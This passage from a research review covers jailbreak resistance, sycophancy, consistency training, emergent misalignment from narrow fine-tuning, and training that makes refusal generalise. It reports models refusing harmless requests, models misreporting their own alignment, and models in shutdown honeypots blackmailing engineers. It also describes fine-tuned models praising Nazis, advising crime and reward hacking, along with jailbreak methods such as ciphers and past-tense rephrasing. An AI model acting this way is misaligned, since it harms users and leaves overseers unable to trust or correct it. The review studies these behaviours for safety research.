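Larger open models failed in the same way, with harmful answers rising from 2% to 63% in Llama 3 70B, but some newer commercial models did not. In tests from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of harmful requests in the notation and refused most of the others by switching back to English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned no answer to any prompt in the notation, which Li and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider. A system that rejects an entire notation is safer against this kind of request, but its refusals depend even more on the form of the text than Llama's do.

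### Less sycophancy, much the same refusal

Measuring behaviours side by side cannot show whether one affects another. A model might help with a harmful request because it is too eager to please. If so, training it to be less sycophantic should also make it refuse such requests more often. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* on three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

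They first collected pairs of sycophantic and independent answers to the same requests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recurring components, gave them the component that differed most between the two kinds of answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, and during this training they steered the models by adding the component's direction, with strength $\beta$, at each token of the answer. They call this compensatory feature injection. Adding a sycophantic direction to make a model less sycophantic sounds backwards, but the injection is temporary. While it is active, it does part of the work of producing sycophantic answers, so the weights have less to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which training balances two pulls, one towards the level $a^\dagger$ that fits the examples and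 one towards the level $a_0$ at which the model started:

$$a^* = \frac{w\,(a^\dagger - \beta) + r\,a_0}{w + r}$$

The weights $w$ and $r$ set the strength of the two pulls. Suppose the examples call for a level of 10, the model starts at 2, and fitting the examples counts three times as much as staying near the starting level. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model at 8. With an injection of 4 during training, the model itself learns a level of only 5, which remains after the researchers remove the injection. An injection of −4 would leave the model at 11.

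The prediction held at modest strengths. In the 35-billion-parameter model, about 33% of answers contained excessive flattery or validation, compared with about 86% after ordinary fine-tuning, a 62% reduction. Refusal of 296 plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 1.7 percentage points. This gain was small even relative to the room left for improvement, at about 9% of the requests that the model had not been refusing. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points and refusal by 7.1. Negative injections made all three models more sycophantic but had little effect on refusal. Injecting random directions could raise refusal as much as injecting the sycophancy direction did.

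Wang and colleagues chose the direction using seven kinds of conflict, including harmful requests, so the design made a connection more likely to appear. Refusal still barely changed, which is fairly good evidence that flattery and compliance with plain harmful requests have largely separate causes in these models. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of sycophancy, such as giving up a correct answer.

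### Refusal when the user pushes

The two behaviours were more closely connected when the user pressed for an answer. Wang and colleagues repeated the harmful requests with a short appeal to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment that urged the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had lowered the refusal rate for these requests by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. With injection, the largest model's refusal rate was 26.4 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, a recovery of about 95% of the loss. The middle model recovered more than half of its loss, and the smallest refused more often than it had before any of this training.

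These results came from stronger injections than the main tests of plain refusal used (30 rather than 5 in the largest model). But even at strength 30, that model's refusal of plain requests rose by only about 5 points, so the injections helped much more under pressure. A plausible explanation is that plain refusal depends mostly on recognising harm, while refusal under pressure also depends on being willing to disappoint the user.

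That reading needs more support. The added text both appealed to the model's goodwill and told it not to refuse, so the injection may have made the models less obedient rather than less eager to please. The researchers ran each training once, chose which versions to report, and describe the stronger settings as exploratory. For the two larger models, the experiment shows only that injection limits damage from sycophantic training, because neither ended up refusing more than the base model had.

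### One training method for sycophancy and jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* treats both a user's mistaken opinion and a jailbreak as irrelevant text added to a request that the model would otherwise handle well. Irpan, Turner and colleagues use the model's own response to the request without that text as the training target. This requires no separate set of ideal answers, but the model must already behave well on the plain request.

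In the version that works on outputs, the model answers the plain request, and training makes it give the same answer when the added text is present. The other version works on activations and penalises the difference between the two prompts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{t,l}(p') - h^{0}_{t,l}(p)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the plain prompt and $p'$ is the prompt with added text. The activation at token $t$ and layer $l$ is $h$ in the model during training and $h^0$ in a frozen copy from before training. The comparison covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share. Irpan and colleagues ran an earlier test that suggested this could work. They copied activations from the plain prompt into a small Gemma model while it read the prompt with a user's opinion, and the rate at which it avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

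Separate copies of each model were trained against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. The table shows how often the models chose a wrong answer the user had suggested, and how often jailbreaks worked on one of the two test sets.

| Model | Training | Chose the user's wrong answer | Jailbreak succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 14.0% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | outputs | 10.8% | 2.9% |
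| Gemini 2.5 Flash | activations | 13.3% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | none | 32.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | outputs | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | activations | 19.9% | 56.3% |

Training on outputs removed 96% of successful jailbreaks in Gemini but only 23% of the sycophantic choices. Some of those choices were probably ordinary mistakes, which this training is not designed to correct. The training also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On one set that resembles harmful requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, so part of what it learned was to refuse requests that looked suspicious. Training on activations lowered that share only to 95.2%, but stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

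Training on outputs and training on activations worked about equally well against sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B, but they do not seem to make the same internal change. In a smaller Gemma model, training on outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and training on activations barely improved the match between outputs. Two models can therefore resist sycophancy equally well for different internal reasons, and a behavioural test alone would not tell them apart.

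Each copy trained on only one problem, so the success of the same method on each does not show that the problems have a common cause. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained against one problem and measured the other, which is a more informative test. Training Gemma 3 27B's outputs on jailbreak data alone also made the model less sycophantic. A method that matched activations inside the MLP blocks transferred in the opposite direction, from sycophancy to jailbreaks. In both cases, the model may have learned something general about ignoring how a request is framed.

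Training one behaviour can make another worse. Some models produce text resembling distress after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. When Gautam and colleagues trained on activations to prevent this, the distress-like text got worse and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. Training on outputs nearly eliminated the distress-like text.

Consistency training can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same methods suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. The increase was largest in base models and almost absent in models that had already learned to follow instructions. When the researchers varied the prompts, the output of reward-hacking models changed about ten times as much as the output of sycophantic models. They suggest that reward hacking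 depends on tricks specific to each task, while agreeing with the user works on almost any task, so consistency training tends to strengthen it.

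## How narrow training changes a model's general character

Training against one behaviour can affect others, as consistency training showed, but usually only related ones. Fine-tuning on a single narrow fault can also change unrelated behaviour. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start praising dictators and recommending crimes. Some researchers think such training changes the character the model plays, while others think the fault spreads mainly to prompts resembling the training data.

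### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The trained model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

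The rate of misconduct depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour, so the 6% figure is a better guide to how common the misconduct was.

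Two controls suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. Betley and colleagues trained one copy of the model on secure code written for the same requests. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither copy became broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that the flaws alone were not enough to cause broad misalignment, and that the original model had responded to the malice implied by giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

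The teaching control, which gives an innocent reason for the insecure code, has not always reduced misalignment. Nadaf trained Qwen 2.5 14B on each version of the code. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the original version.

### How one character could change many behaviours

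According to the persona account, a model learns during pretraining how different characters write and behave, including villains and careless advisers, because it has to predict text by many kinds of author. Later training makes the helpful assistant its usual character. In this account, a persona is the character a model enacts, treated as an internal variable that affects many behaviours at once.

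Fine-tuning examples then act as evidence about which character is speaking. Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can build up:

$$\frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(h \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(D \mid h)} \times \frac{P(r)}{P(h)}$$

Suppose a model can take on either a reckless character or a helpful one, and the reckless character starts with a probability of 1%. The reckless character hides a flaw in half of its programs, while the helpful one does so in 1%. One flawed program in the training data multiplies the odds of the reckless character by 50, raising its probability to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would have supplied it, and the odds would barely change.

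Fine-tuning favours internal changes that make the training examples more likely, and strengthening a reckless character is one such change. That character would also give reckless answers about money, health and politics, so even a small shift of the model towards it could affect its answers on all of these subjects.

### Evidence for personas in the activations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on wrong answers in any one of these subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, and it suggested robbing a bank.

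Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after this training. They took 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them.

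The change in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad answers provided a better test. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though behavioural tests still found no misalignment at that level.

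The ten features represent more than one kind of bad character, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. The type of misbehavior also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

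Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for characters more directly, using persona vectors. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the method runs a model with one system prompt asking it to be evil and another asking it to be kind, then takes the difference in activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the method can generate a trait's vector automatically from a description in ordinary language. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning moved a model further along a trait's vector, the model showed that trait more strongly. Even training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more inclined to evil. Chen and colleagues proposed checking datasets against these vectors before training.

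If different kinds of bad data strengthen the same character, they should also change activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a shared direction of change in activations. Li and colleagues reported that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that were shared by three fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It found three in the same locations in every copy, and their activations could partly substitute for one another.

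Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen 2.5 14B identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

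This is strong evidence that the directions can control misalignment, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. It may have prevented the model from representing any reckless speaker, leaving no narrow behavior to generalize. When Nadaf instead removed the directions after training, misalignment fell by only 36%. The rest may depend on other mechanisms, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

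### Spread through similar prompts

The piggyback hypothesis holds instead that a trained behaviour spreads through input features, such as topic, tone or format, that training prompts share with test prompts. The behaviour could then spread without a change in the model's character. For example, a model that learns to give bad answers to medical questions may also give bad answers about savings, because both kinds of question ask for personal advice.

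Research on prompt similarity supports part of this idea. Li and colleagues took 822 ordinary user prompts and measured how far each prompt's activation was from the training prompts' average, using the model before the bad training. After that training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer with the best fit, so distance is probably a weaker guide to any single answer.

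In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning to predict later alignment scores on individual questions. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores. When the activations for a test prompt overlapped more with those for the training prompts, fine-tuning tended to shift both sets of activations in more similar directions.

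The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote examples such as bad medical advice as code that expressed the same advice, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for human-written documents connected to bad personas. Training on the documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. One possible piggyback explanation is that questions and answers look more like the tests. The result may also fit the persona account, because a model may learn little about its own character from a document in which someone else behaves badly.

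In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give racist answers about photographs of faces. On unrelated questions, its misalignment score was 70.7 out of 100 when the questions included an image and 41.2 when they were text alone. With a smaller adapter, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2. The higher-scoring questions included images, as the training data did, but they also differed from the text-only questions in other ways.

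These studies mostly measure overall similarity between prompts. The piggyback hypothesis specifically predicts that the behaviour spreads through one shared feature, but the studies do not isolate such a feature or show the behaviour spreading through it.

### Experiments that separate the accounts

Suppose a developer trains a model on bad medical advice, then asks it which historical figures it would invite to dinner. If the training gave the model a generally malicious character, it might choose war criminals even though the question is unrelated to medicine. If the behaviour spreads through features that other prompts share with the medical ones, the training should affect this answer less than it affects advice about savings, and adding wording from the medical prompts should make the answer worse.

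Dubiński and colleagues tested how the wording of a prompt affects misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

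Neither account alone fully explains these results. The misconduct went beyond bad code and poisonous recipes, as you would expect from a change of character. But it appeared only when the prompt resembled the bad part of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a conditional persona, which certain cues bring out.

They also returned to the teaching control. GPT-4.1 trained on flawed code for classes behaved well on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included similar wording about preparing a class. If apparent malice were the only cause of the spread, this wording should have made no difference. The original control may have looked safe partly because the test questions did not resemble the training requests. In GPT-4o, however, which Betley and colleagues studied first, the teaching wording produced misaligned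 answers only 0.3% of the time, so the evidence that intent matters looks stronger for that model.

Li and colleagues tested whether different datasets produce the same internal change. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Low cosine similarity can hide shared structure, as the work on truth directions showed, so the effects of removing each direction are more informative. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all bad data strengthens a single evil character.

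Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted harm in the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75, but not in the prompted ones, where the average was −0.08. They take this as evidence against the persona account. But the prompted correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in Olmo the correlation was nearly the same for the prompted and fine-tuned models. The comparison also assumes that a persona learned in training would appear as evenly as a prompted one.

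The evidence best fits a combination of the two accounts, in which pretraining supplies several bad characters, narrow training strengthens one or more of them, and similarity to the training data affects how strongly they appear. Domingues and colleagues still consider the cause an open question, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models, data and training methods.

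### Model size and the timing of the change

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned copies of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on either insecure or secure code and compared them, twice for each model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times. Across these 12 models and GPT-4o, the effect's correlation with model size was 0.67, mostly because of the largest models.

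Training on bad advice can misalign much smaller models. In another of their experiments, training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, perhaps because many of the test questions also concerned safety and harm. The effect again grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.90.

With insecure code, the broad change came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still no worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping at the last safe checkpoint preserved an average of 93% of the task performance. This fits poorly with the persona account, in which a bad character helps the model learn the task. But the character may begin to shift before the answers change, as the early rise in the toxic persona feature suggests.

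### Misalignment or damage

Most studies have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence rule keeps nonsense from counting as misaligned, but it can distort the misalignment rate if incoherent answers are also left out of the total. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers, 40 harmless ones and 50 that make no sense. It is misaligned in 10% of all answers but 20% of coherent ones. If further training turned some of the harmless answers into nonsense, the rate among coherent answers would rise even though the number of harmful answers stayed the same.

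Domingues and colleagues warn that the rates also depend on the judge, and that a model may seem misaligned because it has become less capable. Their benchmark therefore measures capability separately, excludes questions on the subject of the training data, and compares most models with copies trained on good answers to the same prompts. These copies showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning alone, caused it in their experiments.

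Some of what looks like a bad character may be general damage to what the model learned in earlier training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on internet forum answers to chemistry questions and found that the most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Wang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on harmless human-written data made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned.

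### How misaligned models describe themselves

If fine-tuning changes a model's character, the model might also describe itself differently. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct examples. They asked each version about its own character without showing it any of its answers. Across 15 versions, self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness (rank correlation 0.79).

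The models' self-ratings matched their behavior less closely after retraining. Among the trivia models, the average self-rating for misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model mostly recovered. The two smaller models' self-ratings improved greatly, but they still gave many harmful answers.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a larger mismatch in Qwen 2.5 32B. They gave each fine-tuned model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. They also tested each model on 350 sensitive questions, ten times per question.

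| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on code, security and law did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned on other self-assessment questions, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model. Vaugrante and colleagues' code models gave a similar average of 0.36. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, since both found that training on insecure code somewhat changed how models described themselves, but not enough for them to rate themselves as mostly misaligned.

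A model can describe itself accurately without examining its own behaviour. If it is playing a malicious character, it can call itself malicious because the character would. This would explain the self-descriptions of the models trained on financial, medical and sports advice, but not those of the models that gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuning can apparently change a model's behaviour much more than its self-description, or the reverse, so its new character may not be fully unified.

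### A broad change that reverses quickly

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After retraining on about 120 examples of secure code, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

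Dubiński and colleagues found that cues could still bring out misaligned answers after much longer retraining. They trained misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and it then behaved almost perfectly on the usual questions. With the coding template, it still gave misaligned answers, though only 0.41% of the time. That was about ten times as often as without the template, so a test that left the template out would probably have missed the problem.

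Emergent misalignment can therefore affect much of a model's behaviour and still be easy to remove. The persona account could explain both. If the helpful assistant and the bad character both remain available in the model, training only has to change which one is stronger, and a few examples may be enough. Developers might use the same mechanism to spread good behaviour by deliberately training a good character, but that character could be just as easy to displace. Betley and colleagues were not looking for the smallest dataset that would misalign the model, so the contrast between 6,000 insecure examples and 120 secure ones is only weak evidence that the helpful character has an advantage.

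## What in the training makes a behaviour broad or narrow

Training a model on a few thousand examples of bad advice can change how it behaves on many subjects, while a model trained to refuse a harmful request may answer it if the user rephrases it in the past tense. Something in the training must account for this difference, but training runs usually differ in several ways. For instance, a developer who adds explanations to the training data also tends to add more text and better answers. An experiment can identify a cause only if it changes one of these things and keeps the others constant, and few experiments do this.

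### Examples that fit two rules

Suppose a user repeatedly chooses an AI assistant that corrects its past mistakes and addresses her formally over one that treats everyone fairly and addresses her informally. We can't tell from her choices whether she cares about correcting mistakes or about formality. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave models 5, 20 or 40 choices like these and then swapped the styles. The model had to predict whether the same user would now pick the informal assistant that corrects its mistakes or the formal one that treats everyone fairly.

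Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time on average. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the models favoured the style. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving them more examples made almost no difference, as expected when every example fits both rules equally well.

A model that relies on style here isn't making a mistake, because nothing in the examples rules style out. But instructing the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on style. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices. People might find that hard too. The participants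 who checked the benchmark knew the user's values in advance, so their 91% accuracy is not a fair comparison.

The benchmark puts its examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters, so it measures which rule models tend to assume. Fine-tuning might teach them a different one. But fine-tuning data can be ambiguous in the same way, as in the arithmetic training that taught a small Gemma model to confirm whatever a user proposed.

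### Variety in the training situations

The obvious remedy is to vary the features that should not affect the choice. If 10 of the 100 choices in the example above had paired correcting mistakes with informality, the rule about style would predict only 90 of the choices, while the rule about values would predict all 100. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only the case where value and style always coincide, so their results don't show how much variation is enough.

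Anthropic has tried something similar in safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in "honeypots", tests that give the model tools, a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut the model down. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers kept the users' harmful requests from those chats but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the requests. Mixing these versions into the training made the model improve faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant margin.

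Since the requests were the same, new subject matter can't explain the gain. But the honeypots also involve tools, so the change made the training both more varied and more like the test. Other kinds of variety have failed to help. Hopkins and colleagues trained lie detectors on a wider range of lies, and the detectors got no better at recognising new types of lie.

### Reasons given with the behaviour

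Kutasov and colleagues first tried a more direct approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant met a honeypot much like those in the test and behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using instructions such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to act openly, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant in these answers behaved no better than before, but it more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on answers generated with the best set of instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

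This comparison comes close to isolating the reasons. The assistant avoided the bait in both datasets. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. The hidden instructions could still have improved the answers in other ways. The best set of instructions also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans.

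Training on a smaller dataset generalised further. In its conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots, where the model has to act for itself, to roughly 1%, about the same level as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The model also did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

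The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values and character Claude should have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so this result is better evidence that careful answers matter than that the reasons in particular do.

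OpenAI had begun training models on written rules somewhat earlier, with a method described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. The developers put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt and collect answers whose written reasoning refers to them. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so it has to learn to recall the rules by itself. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, another model with access to the rules scores the answers. Under older methods, developers used such rules only to label or choose training examples, and the model had to infer the rules from those examples.

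OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety problems. In one example, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recognises the attempt to get round its rules and refuses. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of reasoning at length. The method also left large gaps, since OpenAI used it on o1-preview, which was among the models that often gave harmful answers to questions in the past tense.

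### Why a bare refusal teaches so little

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, offer an explanation for the weakness of training on short refusals. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests answered with a brief apology, mixed with ordinary requests. The model refused plainly worded harmful requests reliably but often failed against jailbreaks that the training had not included. To explain this, they borrow an informal bound from research on how learning carries over to new data:

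$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the failure rate, $d$ is how much the model's representations of training and test prompts differ, and $\lambda$ is error that the model cannot avoid. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests like those in its training, $\lambda$ is 1%, and $d$ is 40%. The bound then allows a failure rate of up to 43% on the new requests, and any amount of further training on the old ones would lower that limit by only 2 points. A model can learn to give a stock apology in response to crude cues, which leaves $d$ large. In plots of the model's activations, the jailbreaks lay among the harmless requests, which fits this account.

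The researchers also argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed to refuse. When they sampled 128 answers to each jailbreak and counted the jailbreak as successful only if every answer was unsafe, the success rate fell by an average of 60%. This test is very lenient, because a model that answers safely just 2% of the time will produce at least one safe answer in 128 attempts about 92% of the time, and an occasional refusal is weak evidence of knowledge. The researchers then trained the model to reason through written guidelines before it refuses. This improved its resistance to new attacks, but the method also adds self-checks and filters the training answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

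### Three ways of training refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared the effects of training on reasons and changing the training objective in the same models. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it needs no frozen copy of the model. They tested the models on 2,000 varied jailbreaks, 420 prompts that included direct requests and six standard types of attack, and 250 harmless requests that might look harmful.

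| Model | Training | Varied jailbreaks succeeded | Standard attacks succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
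| Qwen3 8B | plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Training with reasoning made every model refuse fewer harmless requests and resist more of the standard attacks than plain training did. Both used the same 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones, so this is fairly good evidence that the reasoning helped models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But the reasoning made little difference against the varied jailbreaks, and none in Qwen.

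Preference training did far better on those jailbreaks, but Nguyen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the training objective. They describe the training data as matched, but ORPO, the preference method, needs pairs of answers, so its models were trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts built around the safety data. Their training included rejected harmful answers, and apparently much more of it was on safety. Some of the gain may also come from a loss of general ability. On 200 general-knowledge questions, Llama scored 35.5% after plain training, 31.5% with reasoning and 28.5% after preference training, where guessing would give about 25%.

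The toxicity experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, where DPO helped and supervised fine-tuning did not, are a cleaner comparison of training objectives. But only DPO used the rejected response in each preference pair, so the training information differed along with the objective.

The three ways of training refusal also affected the models' internals differently. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, a single attention head had the strongest effect on refusal after plain training, while an MLP block in the last layer had the strongest effect after training with reasoning. The directions may differ simply because a model that reasons first does not have to settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt.

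Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods produced refusal that was at once spread over many components, harmless to the model's abilities and easy to correct with a small edit. The components that mattered also varied between model families, so the training method alone does not determine the mechanism.

### What the reward favours

The best-controlled evidence about objectives comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations in twelve domains, including medicine, law and engineering, to exercise fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In a typical case, a warehouse director wants a risky software update pushed to 620 robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation came with specific criteria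 for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another model with the same computing power on the standard training mix alone.

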